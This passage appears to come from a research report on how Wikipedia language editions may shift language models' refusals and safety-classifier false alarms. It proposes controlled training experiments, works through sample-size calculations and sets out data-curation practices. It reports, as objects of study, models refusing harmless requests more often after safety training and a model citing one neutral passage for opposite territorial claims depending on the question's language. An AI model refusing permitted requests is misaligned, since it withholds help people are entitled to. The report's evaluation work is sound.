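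The editions' rules are only one possible reason for the change. GPT-4o rated just 21.5% of the retrieved passages as relevant to who owns the territory, so some models' answers may have depended more on the language of the passages than on their content. The language of the question can also change how a model uses a passage. GPT-4o cited the same neutral English passage about the Spratly Islands in support of Vietnam when the question was in Vietnamese, and in support of China when it was in Chinese.

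Giving GPT-4o passages also raised its agreement with the answer key, from 77% to 80 or 81%. Li and colleagues call this an improvement in factuality. But both the passages and the key come from Wikipedia, so the score may have risen partly because the model repeated Wikipedia more faithfully.

### When is Wikipedia good enough, and what would replace it?

Wikipedia is a reasonable reference for facts that rarely change and that its language editions agree on, such as a dead politician's date of birth. It also works well for testing whether a model has confused two people or how accurately the model reads a passage. It is a much weaker reference for who is an extremist or who owns an island, and a list of famous people can't show how a model treats obscure ones.

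Human judgement is the obvious alternative, but it is expensive across many languages. Ul Islam and colleagues hired five people per language to check 300 texts, but only for five widely used languages. For the other 25, they relied on errors that GPT-4 had inserted and labelled. For BordIRlines, 86 students labelled 543 question-passage pairs, less than 3% of the total. GPT-4o labelled the full set, but it agreed poorly with the students on which country a passage favoured, with an F1 score of 0.26 out of 1.

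Evaluators who want less famous people could choose them from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia's interlanguage links. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) reports 6.5 million people there, about 73 times as many as in Pantheon. But only 38% had a recorded citizenship, and about 53% of the citizenship records were for Western Europe and North America, which have 14% of the world's population. Only 5% had a name entered in Swahili, so evaluators would have to add most Swahili names themselves.

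A test can also start from disputes instead of people. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) describes a test of political refusals built from content that was already controversial or censored. This avoids a fame threshold but leaves out ordinary political questions. The paper concludes that the country concerned did not affect the pattern of refusals, whereas Noels and colleagues found that several models refused more often when asked about people from the model's own country. The choice of material may partly explain the different results.

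Noels and colleagues also used the models as a reference. They counted a model as omitting something important, such as an accusation of war crimes, if at least 80% of the models mentioned it and that model did not. This takes little work and needs no encyclopedia, but most of the models were Western, so the method may exaggerate how much the others omit. The models may also agree because they were trained on the same texts, including Wikipedia.

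Official lists of members of parliament would include politicians whom no encyclopedia covers, so evaluators would need people who know the country's politics to check the answers.

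## How can evaluators measure the effect and reduce it?

Evaluators could isolate the effect by training the same small model several times, changing only the Wikipedia text in one language, and comparing how often each version flags or refuses harmless prompts. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, although researchers have carried out most of its steps separately. Testing finished chatbots takes far fewer resources, but it can't separate Wikipedia's influence from that of other websites. People who assemble training data can already take several precautions, some of which require almost no resources.

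### An experiment that changes only the encyclopedia

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used the closest existing design in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of a partly trained English model and continued pretraining each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or critiques of unsafe answers. They then gave all six the same training, first in following instructions and then in preferring the better of two answers.

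After the instruction training, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. The last training step wasn't about safety, but it lowered the refusal rate by 32 percentage points for the copy trained on web pages and by 24 for the one trained on safety text. Evaluators who tested only after the instruction training would have missed this difference, so a Wikipedia experiment should test the models after every stage.

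The Wikipedia experiment could use five versions of the training text.

| Version | Text in the chosen language | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Articles from before a change of control | Starting point |
| After | The same articles from after the change | Effect of the new wording |
| Source list | The edition without articles that cite sources another edition rejects | Effect of stricter sourcing |
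| Random removal | The edition without equally many articles of similar topic and length | Effect of having fewer articles |
| Web pages | Ordinary web text of the same total length | Effect of more text in the language |

The Croatian edition or Ruwiki could supply the "before" and "after" articles. Johnson and colleagues warn that finding differences between Wikipedia and a copy with deliberately different policies may be trivial. Ruwiki would still be a useful first test. If its changes had no measurable effect on a model, an ordinary sourcing rule would be unlikely to have one.

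The starting model must not have already been trained on the Wikipedia edition being tested. When Tatariya and colleagues tried to train a DeepSeek model further on Wikipedia, it predicted the text well within a few hundred steps, which they took as a sign that it had already been trained on the text. Evaluators need a model with open training data, and they have to remove the edition from that data, including copies in web crawls.

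They also need to control for several other differences:

- **Length.** If the new articles are longer, the model gets more practice in the language. Evaluators can cut each pair of articles to the same number of tokens.
- **Topic.** A source list may remove mostly articles about politics, so the random removal has to take out equally many political articles. Johnson and Lescak recommend sorting articles by their links, which Wikidata identifies in the same way in every language.
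- **Extra text.** Even ordinary web pages changed the answers in the Llama experiment on Chinese state media, as the charts in *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* show. Without the web-page version, evaluators could mistake this kind of change for an effect of Wikipedia.
- **Random seed.** The seed is a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the order of the text. Every version should be trained with the same set of seeds.

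Evaluators would then turn each version into both a safety classifier and a chatbot, using the same examples for each version. They could repeat this with a second set of safety examples. If the "before" and "after" models differ in the same way with both sets, the result probably doesn't depend on one choice of examples. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses a similar design, with two pretrained models and two sets of instructions, to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

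### When and how much?

The result could depend on when the model sees the Wikipedia text during training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a model's preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, and that later training changed it only slightly. This suggests that the altered articles should be in the training data from the beginning.

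Lu and colleagues found that text seen late in training affects refusals more than text seen early. They trained one copy of a model on ordinary web text and then safety text, and another on the same texts in the opposite order. On one test, the later preference training cut the refusal rate by 25 points when the safety text came last and by 44 when it came first. Adding Wikipedia at the end also takes much less compute, since all versions can share the earlier training. A thorough experiment would test both early and late additions, because a late addition alone could miss associations that form early.

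The effect also depends on the amount of text. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the advantage of safety text over web pages was 9 points when the added text equalled 1% of the earlier training. It fell to 3 points at 0.1%, with wide variation between runs, and to about half a point at 0.0125%. The earlier estimate for a ban on one Armenian newspaper was 0.015% of the Armenian text, which would be a far smaller share of a multilingual model's whole training. Evaluators should therefore first test an unrealistically large amount of altered text to find out whether an effect is possible, then reduce the amount to a realistic level.

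### How many prompts and training runs?

Suppose the "before" classifier flags 5% of harmless prompts and the "after" classifier flags 7%. Evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting this difference if it is real, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. If each classifier gets its own prompts, the number needed for each is:

`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²`

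The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. Here `p1` is 0.05 and `p2` is 0.07:

`n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200`

The experiment would need about 2,200 prompts for each classifier, or 4,400 in total.

Giving both classifiers the same prompts usually takes far fewer. A prompt that both flag or both pass gives no information about which classifier is stricter, so only the disagreements matter. Suppose 2.5% of prompts are flagged only by the "after" classifier and 0.5% only by the "before" one. The difference is still two points, but the classifiers disagree on just 3% of prompts:

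`n = 7.84 × 0.03 / 0.0004 ≈ 590`

The reduction in prompts depends on how similar the classifiers' mistakes are. If the mistakes were unrelated, the classifiers would disagree on about 11% of prompts, and evaluators would again need about 2,200 prompts. A small trial can show which case is closer to the truth.

These figures assume that the result for each prompt is independent of the others. But a classifier that flags one question about a strike will probably flag other questions about the same strike. With ten questions per subject and a correlation of 0.1 between results on the same subject, evaluators need 1.9 times as many prompts, or about 4,200 instead of 2,200. They would do better to cover more subjects with fewer questions about each.

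More prompts can't correct for chance differences between training runs. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their seed. Overall scores on one bias test had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, while scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19 points. If false positive rates varied by 1.2 points between seeds, detecting a two-point difference would take about six runs of each version:

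`runs = 2 × 7.84 × 1.21² / 2² ≈ 6`

With so few runs, a more exact calculation would add one or two more. Using the same seeds for every version could reduce the number of runs needed, if a seed that raises the rate in one version also tends to raise it in the others.

### Cheaper checks on finished models

Evaluators who can't train models can test existing ones on subjects where two editions disagree, such as the harbour protest. For comparison, they also need similar subjects where the editions agree, such as another strike of about the same size and fame. They ask harmless questions about both kinds of subject in each language, with web search turned off because the pages it finds could change the answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that giving models a country's state media moved their answers on territorial disputes towards that country's claims.

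The table shows what a result might look like, with invented refusal rates.

| Subjects | National language | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editions disagree | 14% | 6% | 8 points |
| Editions agree | 7% | 5% | 2 points |

A general weakness in the national language would affect both rows, so the difference-in-differences estimate is six points. Detecting small effects this way takes many prompts. If the usual refusal rate is 5%, detecting an extra ten-point gap takes about 210 prompts in each of the four groups, but detecting an extra two-point gap takes about 4,100.

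Native speakers should write or adapt the prompts and grade the answers without knowing which group a subject belongs to. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by looking for ten fixed phrases, such as "I cannot", near the start of an answer. This method agreed with a separate classifier on 97 to 99% of answers, but their test was in English. In the joint exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, models often avoided a direct refusal in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where it would seem impolite. A list of blunt phrases would miss many of those refusals. Two people should grade each answer, because some graders in the exercise changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

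An AI judge is a poor replacement for human reviewers on disputed subjects. Johnson and colleagues point out that nearly all commercial language models were trained on Wikipedia. A judge may therefore have learned one edition's account and treat it as neutral.

Evaluators can also check whether a model has memorised an edition's wording. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, and the models completed them correctly 3 to 10% of the time. Evaluators could do the same with sentences found in only one edition. A correct completion suggests that the model has seen the sentence, though possibly on one of the many websites that copy Wikipedia.

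The same uncertainty affects every check on a finished model, because the national press may describe the protest the same way the Wikipedia edition does. State media accounts for 7.8% of web data in Belarusian and 7.0% in Serbian written in Latin script, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. A company may also have told its model to avoid the subject. The extra six points in the example would justify running the training experiment, but they wouldn't show that Wikipedia was responsible. If evaluators found no extra gap, they could only conclude that any effect was too small for their test to detect.

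### What data builders can do now

The easiest improvement is to record which Wikipedia edition a dataset contains and when it was copied. For example, *Nile-Chat* (2025), which describes models for Egyptian Arabic, identifies its Wikipedia text as the September 2024 snapshot of the Egyptian Arabic edition, with about 80 million words. Anyone who later learns of a problem with that edition can tell whether the snapshot is likely to contain it.

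This edition had a known problem. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single user had created 1.4 million of its articles, or 89%. That user and one other produced most of the articles made by putting English text through Google Translate and simple templates. Both were administrators until Wikipedia's global administrators removed their rights in 2020.

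Data builders should therefore mark articles made by programs or machine translation, but an edition's records may not identify them. Both users had ordinary accounts, so the Egyptian edition's records attribute all of its articles to humans, and a filter for articles created by registered bots would have removed none of them. Alshahrani and colleagues trained a program to detect the translated articles and made the program available online. They chose its training examples using rules about dates, edit counts and editor types instead of having people read the articles, so the program may repeat any mistakes in those rules.

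Alshahrani and colleagues found in earlier work that models trained on such articles performed worse than models trained on human-written ones. But when Tatariya and colleagues removed near-duplicates, a small Cebuano model improved and an Acehnese one got worse. Marking the articles is safer than deleting them because it lets each developer decide what to keep. Johnson and Lescak suggest removing duplicates or giving program-written text less weight in training.

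Johnson and Lescak first recommend including people who know the edition, such as its editors, native speakers and long-time readers. A machine translation of an article can hide faults that a speaker would notice, as the Scots edition showed. They base the recommendation on experience and published research, not on an experiment that compared datasets made with and without speakers.

Data builders should also avoid treating one edition as the standard for all the others. Johnson and colleagues say there is no neutral body of knowledge to compare Wikipedia with, and ask researchers to justify the comparison they choose. They suggest news reports for recent events, textbooks for science and history, and other language editions for subjects tied to a particular culture. There is some evidence for using several editions, since models answered questions about disputed territories more consistently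 across languages when given passages from several editions with the question. Mixing editions in training data may not work as well.

Stricter filtering doesn't reliably reduce bias. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on different selections of web text. Keeping only the top 10% of pages, as ranked by one quality filter, raised a stereotype score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Developers who filter a Wikipedia edition need to check the resulting model for bias, preferably with more than one test.

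### The case against correction

Making the editions more alike could remove knowledge that only one of them has. Samir and colleagues found that English biographies of French people usually lack most of the facts in the French ones. A developer who kept only the facts shared by both editions would lose most of the French article, though the missing facts may be accurate. Johnson and Lescak recommend matched articles for comparing languages, but warn that matching can exclude subjects that matter locally and have no article elsewhere. Matched articles are therefore better suited to tests than to training data.

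Developers might also do more good by spending money on safety data in the language. The multilingual safety training by Neuwinger and colleagues made models much better at refusing harmful requests, even in languages the training left out. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, safety text helped preserve refusals, while web text chosen by a different quality filter did not. No correction to a Wikipedia edition has shown a comparable benefit.

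But more safety data can increase false alarms. The model that Lu and colleagues trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests, and so did Olmo after Neuwinger and colleagues trained it. General safety data is also unlikely to correct a false association about a local protest.

Recording an edition's date costs so little that the objection about money hardly applies. If more money is available, the best first purchase is probably a set of harmless questions about local disputes, written by people who speak the language. Evaluators could use some of the questions to look for false alarms, and developers could train on the rest to make false alarms rarer, whether they came from Wikipedia, the national press or the safety training itself.
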